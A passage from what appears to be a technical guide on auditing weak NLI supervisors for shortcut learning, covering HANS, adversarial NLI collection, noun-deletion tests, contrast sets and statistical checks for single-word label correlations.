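| | The judge resigned, or the artist slept. | The artist slept. | 1% |
| | Probably the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 8% |

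BERT had apparently learned that a clause after *unless* or *if* may be false, but not that the main clause may be false too. An auditor who saw only the 16 percent average for constituents would miss this.

### Scoring each label separately

Half of the HANS pairs are entailments. A model that always answers "entailment" therefore scores 50 percent overall, as does one that always answers "non-entailment", and guessing gives about the same result. If a is the accuracy on entailment pairs and b the accuracy on non-entailment pairs, then

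overall accuracy = (a + b) / 2

share of "entailment" answers = (1 + a − b) / 2

A model that scores 50 percent overall answers "entailment" equally often whether or not that is the correct answer. The score doesn't show which answer the model gives more often. In *Improving Natural Language Inference with a Pretrained Parser*, Pang, Lin and Smith (2019) trained two models on SciTail, a dataset made from science questions, with almost the same overall HANS scores. BERT scored 50.2 percent by answering "entailment" nearly every time. ESIM scored 51.3 percent by rarely answering "entailment", getting only 10 to 15 percent of the entailment pairs right but 88 to 94 percent of the others.

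The two formulas can also recover the accuracy on each class when a paper leaves it out. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025) reports that BERT models trained on MultiNLI scored 52 percent on HANS and answered "entailment" for 94.7 percent of pairs. These figures imply about 97 percent accuracy on entailment pairs and 7 percent on non-entailment pairs.

Near-zero accuracy on one label suggests a systematic error rather than confusion, but it doesn't prove that word overlap is the cause. Every HANS pair has full overlap, so a model that always answers "entailment" would score the same as one that follows the overlap rule. BERT's 84 percent on MultiNLI shows that it doesn't always answer "entailment". For a supervisor with no such score, an auditor can add pairs with the same vocabulary but little overlap, such as "The judge paid the actor" and "The doctor slept". A supervisor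 that follows the overlap rule should get these pairs right.

People make a different pattern of errors. McCoy and colleagues gave HANS pairs to 95 crowdworkers, who were right on 75 percent of entailment pairs and 77 percent of non-entailment pairs. Three linguists averaged 97 percent. The researchers had excluded another 105 crowdworkers for failing simple control questions, and those workers spent about half as long on each pair (4.2 seconds against 8.9). Hurried annotators are the most likely to produce weak labels, but the study doesn't show whether they follow the overlap rule.

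### Missing examples or a fixed rule

A model may fail on HANS because it can't learn the correct rule, or because its training data had too few examples to learn it from. To find out which, McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs from the same thirty templates to MultiNLI, increasing its size by about 8 percent, and retrained all four models. BERT then scored 100 percent on every part of HANS and did no worse on MultiNLI. DA still scored only 26 percent on the non-entailment pairs for lexical overlap, as expected, because it can't use word order.

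Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, turn this idea into a general test. They continue training a model on a small number of examples from a diagnostic set, then test it on both the diagnostic set and the original data.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The diagnostic score catches up and the original score holds | The original data had too few such examples |
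| Neither score changes | The model has difficulty with the task itself |
| The original score falls | The two datasets conflict, perhaps because one has shortcuts of its own |

"Inoculation by Fine-Tuning" didn't test HANS. One of the sets it used adds "and true is true" to each hypothesis, which lowers word overlap without changing the right answer. Another adds "and false is not true" to test for a negation shortcut. For each of these sets, fine-tuning ESIM on 100 examples from the set closed more than 90 percent of the gap between its accuracy there and on the original test set. On a set of misspelled sentences, fine-tuning hardly helped.

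On a set about numerical reasoning, 100 examples closed the whole gap, but ESIM's accuracy on MultiNLI fell substantially. ESIM probably didn't learn arithmetic from so few examples. Three simple rules can score above 80 percent on that set. For instance, 35 percent of its hypotheses contain "more than" or "less than", and 95 percent of those are labeled "neutral". Diagnostic sets can have shortcuts too, so an auditor who builds a set should check that simple rules can't solve it.

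For someone auditing weak labels, this objection affects how to fix the errors more than whether they exist. A supervisor trained on too few counterexamples will still mislabel the ones in the pool. But if the problem is missing examples, training the supervisor on a few hundred gold counterexamples might fix it before it labels anything.

### Models that learn the templates

BERT's perfect score after retraining could simply mean that it had learned the thirty patterns. McCoy and colleagues checked this by leaving six templates out of the added data, training again, and testing on the six. They did this five times, so that each template was left out once. BERT's results varied a great deal:

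| Template left out of training | Correct label | Trained on MultiNLI only | With the other templates added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | non-entailment | 0% | 100% |
| Relative clause on the subject | non-entailment | 1% | 93% |
| Clause after *unless* or *if* | non-entailment | 50% | 100% |
| Clause after *because* | entailment | 100% | 3% |
| Passive premise | entailment | 100% | 0% |

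The first two rows suggest that BERT learned something more general than the templates. The next two come from a single training run, in which BERT switched to answering "non-entailment" for almost any clause that followed a word like *unless* or *because*. An auditor who tested only the non-entailment pairs would have recorded this as an improvement from 50 to 100 percent. The added passive examples were all non-entailment, and BERT seems to have learned that a passive premise means "non-entailment".

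McCoy and colleagues also tested BERT on an outside dataset of comparisons, where the hypothesis swaps the two things compared. Training on the HANS-like pairs raised BERT's accuracy on non-entailment from 28 to 73 percent for short sentences, but only from 26 to 33 percent for long ones. Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) warn in *Diversify Your Datasets* that a model that improves after training on one diagnostic set may still fail another that tests the same phenomenon with, say, more complex sentences.

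An auditor who uses templates to repair a supervisor should therefore test it on different templates. HANS has been public since 2019, so a recent language model may have been pretrained on its pairs. Writing a few new templates takes little work and avoids this problem.

### Unnatural sentences

A model might fail on "The judges paid in the office danced" because few people would write such a sentence. Some HANS sentences also mislead people. McCoy and colleagues mention an experiment in which some participants who read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic" said that Jerry had played the violin.

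Strange wording can't explain most of the results, though. "The lawyer thanked the actor" is an ordinary sentence, and BERT got none of the pairs of that type right. The error also appears in natural text. When McCoy and colleagues trained BERT a hundred times, all hundred models gave the wrong answer on 526 of MultiNLI's 9,815 development pairs. Some of these were contradictions with high word overlap. In one, a man leaves one horse behind and borrows another, and the hypothesis swaps the horses' names. A sensible precaution is to collect some natural counterexamples from the label pool and check whether the supervisor fails on those too.

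### Variation between training runs

The hundred BERT models varied widely on the HANS pairs where the shortcuts fail:

| Non-entailment pairs | Lowest | Mean | Highest | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 5% | 28% | 55% | 12 points |
| Subsequence | 1% | 5% | 14% | 2 points |
| Constituent | 3% | 13% | 24% | 4 points |

No run scored more than 4 percent on the passive pairs where the overlap rule fails, but scores on pairs with a prepositional phrase ("The tourist by the banker called the judges") ranged from 4 to 76 percent across runs. *UNMASK* (2026) still found large variation, reporting a score of 9.5 percent, plus or minus 9.8 points, for BERT on lexical overlap.

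McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can reach many different solutions that fit MultiNLI equally well, and that chance determines which one it reaches. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) supports this, reporting that BERT models that follow the overlap rule and those that use grammar lie in separate low-error regions of the space of possible weights.

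An auditor should therefore test the exact model that labeled the pool, because another run of the same training recipe may behave quite differently. The variation also limits what a comparison between students can detect. If the scores of individual students have a standard deviation of 12 points, the difference between the averages of five weakly trained students and five control students has a standard error of

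12 × √(1/5 + 1/5) ≈ 7.6 points

so a difference of less than about 15 points could easily be chance. Templates on which every run gives similar results need fewer students.

### Scores of newer language models

Recent language models do much better than BERT, but many are still strongly biased toward one answer. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested prompted models on 3,000 HANS pairs for each shortcut. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned two models on only 1,000 MultiNLI examples and tested them on all of HANS. The table gives averages over the three shortcuts.

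| Model | How it was used | MultiNLI | HANS entailment | HANS non-entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | prompt without examples | 85.6% | 96% | 85% |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B | prompt without examples | 54.3% | 98% | 16% |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | prompt without examples | 57.7% | 69% | 43% |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | prompt with three examples | 57.8% | 100% | 3% |
| Mistral 7B | prompt without examples | 49.4% | 54% | 82% |
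| Llama 3.1 8B | fine-tuned | 92.0% (two labels) | 99.9% | 39.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | fine-tuned | 92.8% (two labels) | 99.2% | 45.1% |

A prompted labeler's HANS score applies only to the prompt that produced it. Adding three worked examples from MultiNLI to Llama 2 Chat 70B's prompt left its ordinary accuracy unchanged but reduced its accuracy on non-entailment pairs from 43 to 3 percent. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning instead, that accuracy was 47 percent.

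Telling a model about the shortcut during training helps a little. Gao and colleagues added a training objective based on a written warning against word overlap. Non-entailment accuracy rose to 47.5 percent for Llama and 50.3 percent for Qwen, about what guessing would give. Preference training may not fix the problem either. In *C2PO* (2025), models trained with standard preference methods scored above 60 to 80 percent on MultiNLI but only about 50 percent on HANS. These overall scores don't show which answer the models preferred.

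GPT-4o did better in tests by Min and colleagues, scoring 82 percent on HANS and 91 percent on MultiNLI. When they added a graph of each sentence's meaning to the prompt, the model's HANS score rose to 87 percent, but its MultiNLI score fell to 75 percent. The graphs exaggerated small differences between sentences, which made the model more likely to answer "non-entailment" whether or not that was correct.

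HANS is therefore still useful for small supervisors. Models of 7 to 13 billion parameters differ widely on it, and *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) uses it to measure the same weakness in a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B. Even GPT-4 got only 73.5 percent of the non-entailment pairs for subsequences right, though it got all of those for lexical overlap. These results don't cover the strongest models of late 2026, which may well get nearly every pair right. For a supervisor at that level, a high score on HANS would rule out only a crude form of the shortcut, and an auditor would need harder examples.

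## Examples written to fool a model: adversarial NLI

Templates catch only the shortcuts that their author suspected. Another approach is to pay people to look for errors while the model answers live. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) did this over three rounds and published the resulting set of about 169,000 premise–hypothesis pairs as ANLI. They gave each writer a target label but did not specify what kind of mistake to provoke.

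### The collection loop

1. A writer, hired through an online task site, sees a short passage (the premise) and a target label: entailment, neutral or contradiction.
2. The writer makes up a hypothesis for which that label is correct.
3. The model labels the pair, and the writer sees the probability it gives to each label.
4. If the model is right, the writer tries again with the same passage and label, up to 5 times in the first round and 10 times in later rounds. If the model is wrong, the writer suggests why.
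5. Two other people check the label, and a third decides if they disagree. The pair counts as a model error only if two checkers agree with the writer.
6. The researchers train a stronger model on the new pairs and begin the next round.

In one pair from round 2, the passage defines melee weapons as those used in hand-to-hand combat, in contrast with ranged weapons. The writer, whose target label was "contradiction", wrote "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." The model predicted "entailment". One checker chose "contradiction", another chose "neutral", and a third chose "contradiction".

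The checking step removes many apparent model errors. In round 1, the model disagreed with the writer on 29.7 percent of hypotheses, but only 18.3 percent were verified errors. In rounds 2 and 3, about half of the apparent errors failed the check. An auditor who skipped the check would blame the supervisor for many writers' mistakes, or for pairs with no clear answer.

Even verified labels can be doubtful. In one passage, a man gave all the information he felt comfortable sharing, and the hypothesis is that he gave some of it. The gold label is "contradiction", but anyone who gave all of it also gave some, so the model's answer of "entailment" is defensible. Another pair concerns two films with the same title, from 1978 and 2004. The hypothesis "Toolbox Murders is both 41 years old and 15 years old" is labeled "entailment", which was correct in 2019 but no longer is. An expert flagged only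 3 to 4 percent of a sample as ambiguous or debatable, so such cases seem rare.

### Three rounds

The first target was BERT-Large, trained on MultiNLI and on SNLI, an older NLI dataset with image captions as premises. Later rounds used RoBERTa, a stronger successor to BERT, and added training data from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | BERT-Large | RoBERTa | RoBERTa |
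| Training data | SNLI, MultiNLI | the same, plus FEVER and round 1 | the same, plus round 2 |
| Passages | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, news, fiction, transcripts, how-to articles |
| Training / test pairs | 16,946 / 1,000 | 45,460 / 1,000 | 100,459 / 1,200 |
| Verified errors per 100 hypotheses | 18.3 | 8.1 | 8.6 |
| Mean tries per verified error | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Mean time per verified error | 199 s | 355 s | 284 s |
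| Target model's accuracy on the test set | 0% | 19.3% | 20.4% |
| BERT trained on all rounds | 57.4% | 48.3% | 43.5% |
| XLNet trained on all rounds | 67.6% | 50.7% | 48.3% |
| RoBERTa trained on all rounds | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |

The test sets contain only verified model errors, so BERT necessarily scored 0 percent in round 1, though it scored about 87 percent on MultiNLI. In rounds 2 and 3, Nie and colleagues trained several copies of RoBERTa with different random seeds and picked one at random for each turn, so that writers couldn't exploit the quirks of a single copy. The target's score is above zero in these rounds because a pair had to fool only the copy picked for that turn. The score is still well below the 33 percent expected from guessing, so the copies shared many weaknesses.

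The fooling rate rose slightly in round 3 because of the new kinds of text. On Wikipedia passages alone it fell to 6.9 percent.

### Unexpected errors without a known cause

The writers found errors that a template author would probably never have considered. One news report describes a motorcyclist who hit a lamppost. The hypothesis "The Lamppost was stationary" follows because lampposts don't move, but the model answered "neutral". Nie and colleagues sorted 500 development pairs from each round by the kind of inference involved. They found that 58 percent needed reasoning or outside facts and 27 percent involved numbers or quantities, neither of which HANS tests.

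However, a pair that fools the model doesn't show why the model failed. The model may have got the melee pair wrong because it matched words, because it ignored "by contrast", or for some other reason, and the writer's suggestion is only a guess. Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, made the errors easier to study by hand-coding all three development sets in finer categories of inference. An auditor can use such categories to find where a supervisor is weak. But knowing that a supervisor fails on numbers doesn't reveal the rule it follows instead, which a student might copy.

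As with HANS, how often an error appears in ANLI does not indicate how often it appears in a label pool. In round 1, 38 percent of the sampled errors involved numbers. Nie and colleagues suggest that writers favored numbers and dates because most Wikipedia articles give dates in their first line. The share would have been different with other passages or with writers who had other habits.

Adversarial writing doesn't remove every shortcut either. Nie and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the same data but showed it only the hypotheses. It scored 46.3 percent in round 2 and 42.8 percent in round 3, less than three points below the version that also saw the premises. A hypothesis-only model trained on just SNLI and MultiNLI scored 62 percent on MultiNLI but no better than guessing on ANLI, so the cues from the older datasets no longer worked and the ANLI writers had introduced new ones.

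### Fairness to other models

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that collecting a model's failures is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. A new model can beat the target by making fewer errors or just different ones, since the test set lacks the inputs that would expose the different errors. Selecting only failures can also remove whole skills from the test set if the target has mastered them. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) adds that example writers may concentrate on a few properties of the target and overrepresent rare events.

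ANLI's results support the objection. When BERT and RoBERTa are both trained on SNLI and MultiNLI, RoBERTa scores about 4 points higher on MultiNLI. On round 1, which targeted BERT, RoBERTa scores 47.6 percent and BERT scores 0. On round 3, which targeted RoBERTa, BERT scores higher, with 28.8 percent to RoBERTa's 22.1.

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested 18 models on adversarial evaluation sets, built mostly with an automatic filter called AFLite. The filter takes one model's internal representation of each item, trains many simple classifiers on random parts of the data, and discards the items that most of the classifiers get right. When the strongest model supplied the representations, no model scored above 45 percent on what remained of MultiNLI, although most had scored between 80 and 90 percent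 on the full set. Nearly every model dropped several places in the ranking when the filter used that model's own pretrained version, and none rose. The filter also tended to keep items on which human annotators disagreed, so part of the added difficulty may come from doubtful labels.

Phang and colleagues' smaller test on ANLI gave similar results. Most models trained on SNLI and MultiNLI scored at chance on rounds 2 and 3, but RoBERTa-large, the target, scored clearly below chance. They don't draw a strong conclusion from this, because ANLI had only two kinds of target model.

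Supporters of the method have proposed remedies. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), who present Dynabench, a platform for this kind of data collection, recommend targeting several model architectures, testing on all earlier rounds as well as the latest, and adding ordinary examples. They began a fourth NLI round with two architectures, but concede that nobody can include models that don't exist yet.

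Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) found in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* that adversarial writing can make data more varied, contrary to the worry that it narrows the data. They ran 20 rounds on ten passages with three groups of writers. One group had no model to fool, one faced a fixed model, and one faced a model that the researchers retrained after every round. The last group wrote the most varied hypotheses, and a hypothesis-only classifier scored 69.7 percent on them, against 75.4 percent on the ordinary hypotheses written without a model. RoBERTa trained on the last group's hypotheses made 26 percent fewer errors on an expert-written test set than RoBERTa trained on the ordinary ones, although the ordinary data did better for the first four rounds. None of the three datasets improved accuracy on HANS, so training on adversarial examples may not stop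 a supervisor from relying on the overlap rule.

Bowman and Dahl are concerned with ranking models, whereas an auditor wants to find one supervisor's errors, so a test set fitted closely to that supervisor helps. The close fit becomes a problem again when the auditor tests the student on the same pairs. The supervisor scores close to zero on them because they were chosen for its errors, so almost any student will appear to improve on it. The auditor can avoid this by comparing the student with a control student, since both start from the same pretrained model and nobody chose the pairs to fool either one.

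### Current models and missing nouns

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight language models on MultiNLI and ANLI before and after deleting every noun from the premises and hypotheses. In earlier experiments of this kind, people found many of the altered items difficult or impossible to label, so a model that still does well is probably using something other than the meaning of the pair.

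To compare models with different starting scores, they calculated how much of each model's advantage over guessing survived:

share kept = (accuracy without nouns − chance) / (original accuracy − chance)

RoBERTa's accuracy on MultiNLI fell from 87.8 to 72.8 percent. Chance is 33.3 percent, so RoBERTa kept 39.5 of its 54.5 points above chance, or about 72 percent. The table gives the original accuracy and the share kept. ANLI figures are averages over the three rounds.

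| Model | MultiNLI accuracy | Share kept | ANLI accuracy | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | 87.8% | 72% | 56.1% | 24% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 63% | 75.2% | 29% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3% | 70% | 61.6% | 19% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8% | 68% | 51.4% | 14% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2% | 47% | 55.6% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 56% | 71.4% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 49% | 57.7% | 25% |
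| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 36% | 63.6% | 23% |
| Grok 4.7 (reasons first) | 71.8% | 43% | 77.9% | 38% |

ANLI is still hard for models of the size people often use as cheap labelers. The four open models in the table, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, got between a quarter and a half of the examples wrong. The table doesn't include the strongest models of late 2026.

The systems that answer directly kept 36 to 72 percent of their advantage on MultiNLI but only 14 to 29 percent on ANLI. Size made little difference, as the two OLMo models show. Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, kept nearly as much on ANLI as on MultiNLI. That might mean reasoning reduces the use of shortcuts, but the evidence comes from one model tested on 400 items per task.

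### Correcting for a default answer

When the nouns were missing, some models gave the same answer almost every time. Muse Glimmer gave the same answer on at least 96 percent of items in MultiNLI and round 1 of ANLI. A model like this may still detect some difference between the items, but its answers rarely show it.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for this by centering the scores. For each possible answer, they averaged the model's score over all items, subtracted that average from the score on each item, and then took the highest result. Here is a hypothetical item, with log-probabilities as scores:

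| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on this item | −1.0 | −0.6 | −2.6 |
| Average over all items | −2.0 | −0.3 | −2.5 |
| Centered score | +1.0 | −0.3 | −0.1 |

The model answers "neutral", but it gives "entailment" a much higher score than usual, so the centered answer is "entailment". DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept 22 percent of its advantage on MultiNLI by its raw answers and 49 percent after centering. Mistral and Grok returned no scores, so their figures are not centered.

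Centering can help an auditor distinguish a supervisor with a default answer from one that can't tell the items apart. It works best when the gold labels are balanced, because otherwise it may remove a justified preference. Counts of wrong labels in the pool should still use the raw answers.

### Memorized items or cues in the wording

MultiNLI is older than ANLI and widely copied, so the models might simply remember its items. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked for signs of this in three ways:

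- They hid a word in each item and asked Qwen to restore it. When the word appeared nowhere else in the item, Qwen succeeded nearly as often on ANLI as on MultiNLI.
- They measured how likely OLMo and Qwen found the rarest words in each item. OLMo's scores were highest on ANLI's first two rounds, probably because it knew the Wikipedia passages.
- They searched OLMo's public training data for 13-word sequences from the items. They found 72 percent of round 1 premises but only 21 percent of MultiNLI premises. Long hypotheses from either dataset rarely appeared.

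Items whose premise appeared in the training data held up no better than the others when words were missing. Of 80 comparisons, 7 showed a reliable difference, and these went in both directions. The search could have missed reworded copies, and it used the training data of an earlier OLMo version, so it doesn't rule out memorization.

Cues in the hypothesis explain the results better. A simple classifier given only the hypotheses got 54.3 percent of MultiNLI right but only 42 to 43 percent of ANLI. Removing nouns lowered the accuracy of Qwen and the two OLMo models by 2.0 to 7.5 points less on the MultiNLI items that this classifier got right than on the rest. Keeping only nouns and verbs, which removes words such as *not* and *never*, lowered their accuracy more on these items than on the rest. The hosted models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek, Mistral and Grok) did not show this pattern on MultiNLI.

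The best evidence comes from 368 new items that none of the models could have seen. The premises came from Wikipedia text written after September 1, 2026. Two other language models wrote hypotheses for them, some in the style of MultiNLI and others with instructions to avoid its known cues. Volunteers then checked the labels, which left 168 MultiNLI-style items, 148 items without the cues, and 52 pairs of sentences from different versions of the same article.

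When nouns were removed, all eight models kept more of their advantage on the MultiNLI-style items (50 to 75 percent) than on the cue-free ones (37 to 57 percent). When only nouns and verbs were left, all seven models tested that way kept more of it on the cue-free items. The exact figures are uncertain because most items had one human label and the cue-free hypotheses were longer, but such a consistent reversal is hard to explain by memory.

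The models got 93 to 98 percent of the complete cue-free items right, so they can usually draw the inference without cues. Deleting nouns shows what a model relies on when it has little else to use, but it doesn't show that the model depends on cues when the text is intact. To find out whether a supervisor follows a cue on normal inputs, an auditor still needs counterexamples with intact text.

### Running a new round on the supervisor

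The published ANLI pairs fooled BERT and RoBERTa, so for a current supervisor they are just a hard test. To find that supervisor's own errors, an auditor has to run a new round in which people write examples to fool it. A new round is worthwhile if the supervisor already passes the tests for known shortcuts and its labels will train an important model. If it still fails on HANS, fixing that first is cheaper. If the main question is how many labels are wrong, the money is better spent on gold labels for a random sample of the pool.

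The writers should work with the exact model, prompt and settings that label the pool, and with passages from that pool. Editing real inputs may work better than inventing new ones. In a sentiment task on Dynabench, Kiela and colleagues got more varied sentences from writers who edited real reviews than from those who wrote from scratch.

The auditor should also keep the attempts that failed to fool the supervisor, after checking their labels. If negation causes the errors, it should be more common among the successful attempts than among the failed ones with the same gold label. The auditor can then use a set of new pairs to test directly whether negation is the cause. Automated searches for unlisted shortcuts can do some of this work.

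Kiela and colleagues estimate that an ANLI example costs about $1.00, compared with $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MultiNLI. An auditor should budget more for each verified error. Bowman and Dahl estimate that writing an NLI example takes at least a minute and labeling one takes at least 45 seconds, and they assume pay of $15 an hour. At the fooling rate of round 2, a verified error takes about 12 attempts, or 12 minutes of writing. If half of the apparent errors fail the check, two people must each check two pairs for every verified error, which adds 3 minutes. Those 15 minutes cost $3.75 per error, or about $1,100 for 300 errors, before platform fees and training.

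A better supervisor costs more to test. If only one attempt in 50 produces a verified error, the same calculation gives about $13 per error, or $4,000 for 300. It makes sense to start with a few hundred attempts and count the successes. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the fooling rate for those writers and passages is probably below 1 percent. The share of wrong labels in the pool could still be higher, because the writers may never have tried the kind of input the supervisor gets wrong.

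## Small edits that change the correct answer: contrast sets and counterfactually augmented data

HANS and ANLI use sentences written for the test, so a supervisor may fail on some of them because the text is unfamiliar. A contrast set stays closer to the real data because it consists of existing items with small edits that change the correct label. It tests whether the model changes its answer too.

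In the sentence "They demanded talks with local US commanders", a parser (a program that works out grammatical structure) should attach "with" to "talks". If the sentence ends "with great urgency" instead, "with" should attach to "demanded". A parser that attaches "with" to the same word both times has not used the words after it, which alone determine the correct attachment.

### Points near an original item

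Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, define contrast sets geometrically. Let x be an original input, d a measure of distance between inputs and ε a small number. The local decision boundary around x is the set of all inputs x′ with d(x, x′) < ε, each with its correct label y′. A contrast set is any sample of these points, usually chosen so that y′ differs from the label of x. Contrast consistency is the share of contrast sets on which a model gets every item right. The published figures include the original input in each set.

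Nobody has a good distance measure for sentences, so in practice an expert decides what counts as a small change. Language-processing researchers wrote the contrast sets, and most of them worked on datasets they had helped to build. They covered ten datasets and produced up to about 1,000 edited items for each. Most edits took one to three minutes, or 17 to 50 hours per 1,000. Parsing edits took 10 to 15 minutes, because few sentences allow the change and the editor has to redo the grammatical analysis.

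Unlike ANLI's writers, the editors did not look at a model's answers while they worked, so they did not select items based on one model's errors.

Gardner and colleagues tested a strong model of the time on each dataset. Six of the ten results are below, in percent accuracy (F1 for DROP).

| Dataset | Task | Original items | Edited items | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Sentiment of film reviews | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
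| PERSPECTRUM | Whether an argument supports a claim | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions about a passage | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| NLVR2 | Whether a sentence is true of two photographs | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| DROP | Questions that need counting or arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| UD English | Attachment of a prepositional phrase | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

Model scores fell by 4.6 to 25.7 points across the ten datasets. The edited items could be harder, so the researchers also tested themselves on four of the datasets, using items that someone else had edited. On film reviews, their accuracy fell by 0.4 points and the model's by 9.6. On Quoref, a reading task about what pronouns refer to, people lost 6.8 points and the model lost 15.1, so difficulty may explain a good part of the model's drop.

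Recording what each edit changed makes the failures easier to interpret. In DROP, questions about which of two events came first usually follow the order of the passage, so a model can succeed by assuming that order. The model scored 67.5 on edits that added a reasoning step, but only 47.3 on edits that reordered events.

### A baseline for consistency

Consistency can be much lower than accuracy because one error makes a model fail the whole set. If a model is right on each item with probability a, and its errors are independent, its consistency on sets of k items is aᵏ. With 80 percent accuracy and four items per set, that is 0.8⁴, or 41 percent, so a gap of this size is not by itself evidence of a shortcut.

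The same accuracy allows other values. If the errors all fall in the same sets, consistency is 80 percent, and if no two errors share a set, it is 20 percent. The comparison with the independent case is therefore more informative than the consistency score itself. For sets with one original and one edit, the baseline is the product of the two accuracies:

| Dataset | Original accuracy × edited accuracy | Observed consistency |
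|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 79.0% | 77.8% |
| PERSPECTRUM | 77.4% | 78.8% |
| UD English | 29.8% | 17.3% |

For the first two datasets, consistency adds almost no information beyond the accuracies. The parser, however, got both versions right in 17.3 percent of pairs, which together with its two accuracies implies that it got exactly one version right in 76 percent and neither in 7 percent. A parser that picked the attachment from the words before the edit, such as "demanded talks with", would produce this pattern, and Gardner and colleagues interpret the result this way. An auditor should look for consistency well below the baseline, since it means that the model often gives the same answer to both versions.

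Consistency above the baseline means that the errors cluster in certain sets, perhaps because some passages are difficult throughout. BoolQ has about five edits per set. If the sets were equal in size and the errors independent, consistency would be below 20 percent, but the model reached 59 percent. Uneven set sizes explain some of the gap, though probably not all.

The baseline should use the accuracy on each side of the pair rather than the overall average. Yadav and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?*, tested detectors of misogyny in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. In 72 of their pairs, one sentence insults a woman with a slur and the other condemns the use of the same slur. Their best conventional classifier got all 72 condemnations right but missed 14 of the 72 insults. Its consistency was therefore 58 out of 72, or 81 percent, the same as its accuracy on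 the insults. The consistency score alone does not show that all the errors were missed insults.

Consistency can still separate models with similar accuracy. On the full set of 416 items, two of their classifiers differed by about 2 points in accuracy (82.5 and 84.7 percent) but by 12 points in consistency (58.9 and 71.2 percent). A frontier language model got every item right, so a set like this is mainly useful for weaker supervisors.

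### When a single word predicts the label

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, explain statistically why edits can remove a shortcut and when they don't. They start from a strict standard for tests of language understanding: no single feature should carry any information about the label. With two equally common labels, this means

p(y = 1 | xᵢ = 1) = 1/2

for every feature i, such as the presence of a particular word. "Amazing" appears mostly in positive reviews, but a competent reader wouldn't rely on it, because the writer may be negating it or being sarcastic. The paper concedes that using the word is sensible if the goal is only to classify typical reviews. For an auditor, the word matters because a supervisor that relies on it will mislabel the reviews where it misleads.

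Such correlations arise easily. Suppose that people collect data from a source that meets the standard, but whenever they see "amazing" in a negative review, they discard the review with probability r and draw another. For every positive review with the word, they keep on average 1 − r negative ones. The share of positive reviews among those with the word is then

1 / (1 + 1 − r) = 1 / (2 − r)

which is two thirds if r is one half. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't change this share.

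To find such words, *Competency Problems* uses a standard test. If a word occurs n times, p̂ is the share of those occurrences with a given label, and p₀ is the share expected without a correlation, then

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

SNLI has three balanced labels, so p₀ is one third. A word that goes with one label 36 percent of the time has a z of 0.6 if it occurs 100 times and 5.7 if it occurs 10,000 times. The paper tests 28,000 words at once, and correcting for this puts the threshold at about 5. Many ordinary words exceed it. "For" and "to" have the strongest association with "neutral", and "there" has the strongest with "entailment".

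Models learn these weak associations. The researchers gave a model trained on SNLI one word at a time. On average, it assigned a label 8 to 15 points more probability when given the words most associated with that label than when given the least associated words. Single words are unusual inputs, so this measures the model's bias toward a label rather than its behavior on whole sentences.

### When edits remove the correlation

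Now suppose that an editor changes part of each review but leaves "amazing" in place. If p is the share of the original reviews with the word that are positive, and s is the probability that an edit changes the label, then the share among the edited reviews is

p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s

With p = 0.8, the share stays at 80 percent if edits never change the label and falls to 20 percent if they always do, where the correlation is just as strong in the opposite direction. The share reaches 50 percent only if edits change the label half the time.

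The general result in *Competency Problems* also covers edits that add or remove the word. If features and edits are independent of one another, the edited data is free of single-word correlations in only three cases: the original data had none, the edits switch every feature, or the label changes half the time. The second case would require adding every missing word to every text. *Competency Problems* recommends the third only as a guideline, because human editors choose their words with the new label in mind, which violates the independence assumption.

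The BoolQ and IMDb contrast sets fit this account. For BoolQ, the median word had a label-change rate of 0.43, and almost no word in the edited questions had a significant correlation with the label. For IMDb, every edit changed the label, and the edited reviews were about as skewed as the originals.

A test set usually includes the originals too. If each original has one edited version with the opposite label, a word that stays in both appears once with each label, so a supervisor that relies on that word alone gets exactly one of the two right. Label-changing edits are therefore good for exposing reliance on words that editors keep. The words that editors insert are not balanced across labels in this way.

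### Reviews and sentence pairs that crowd workers revised

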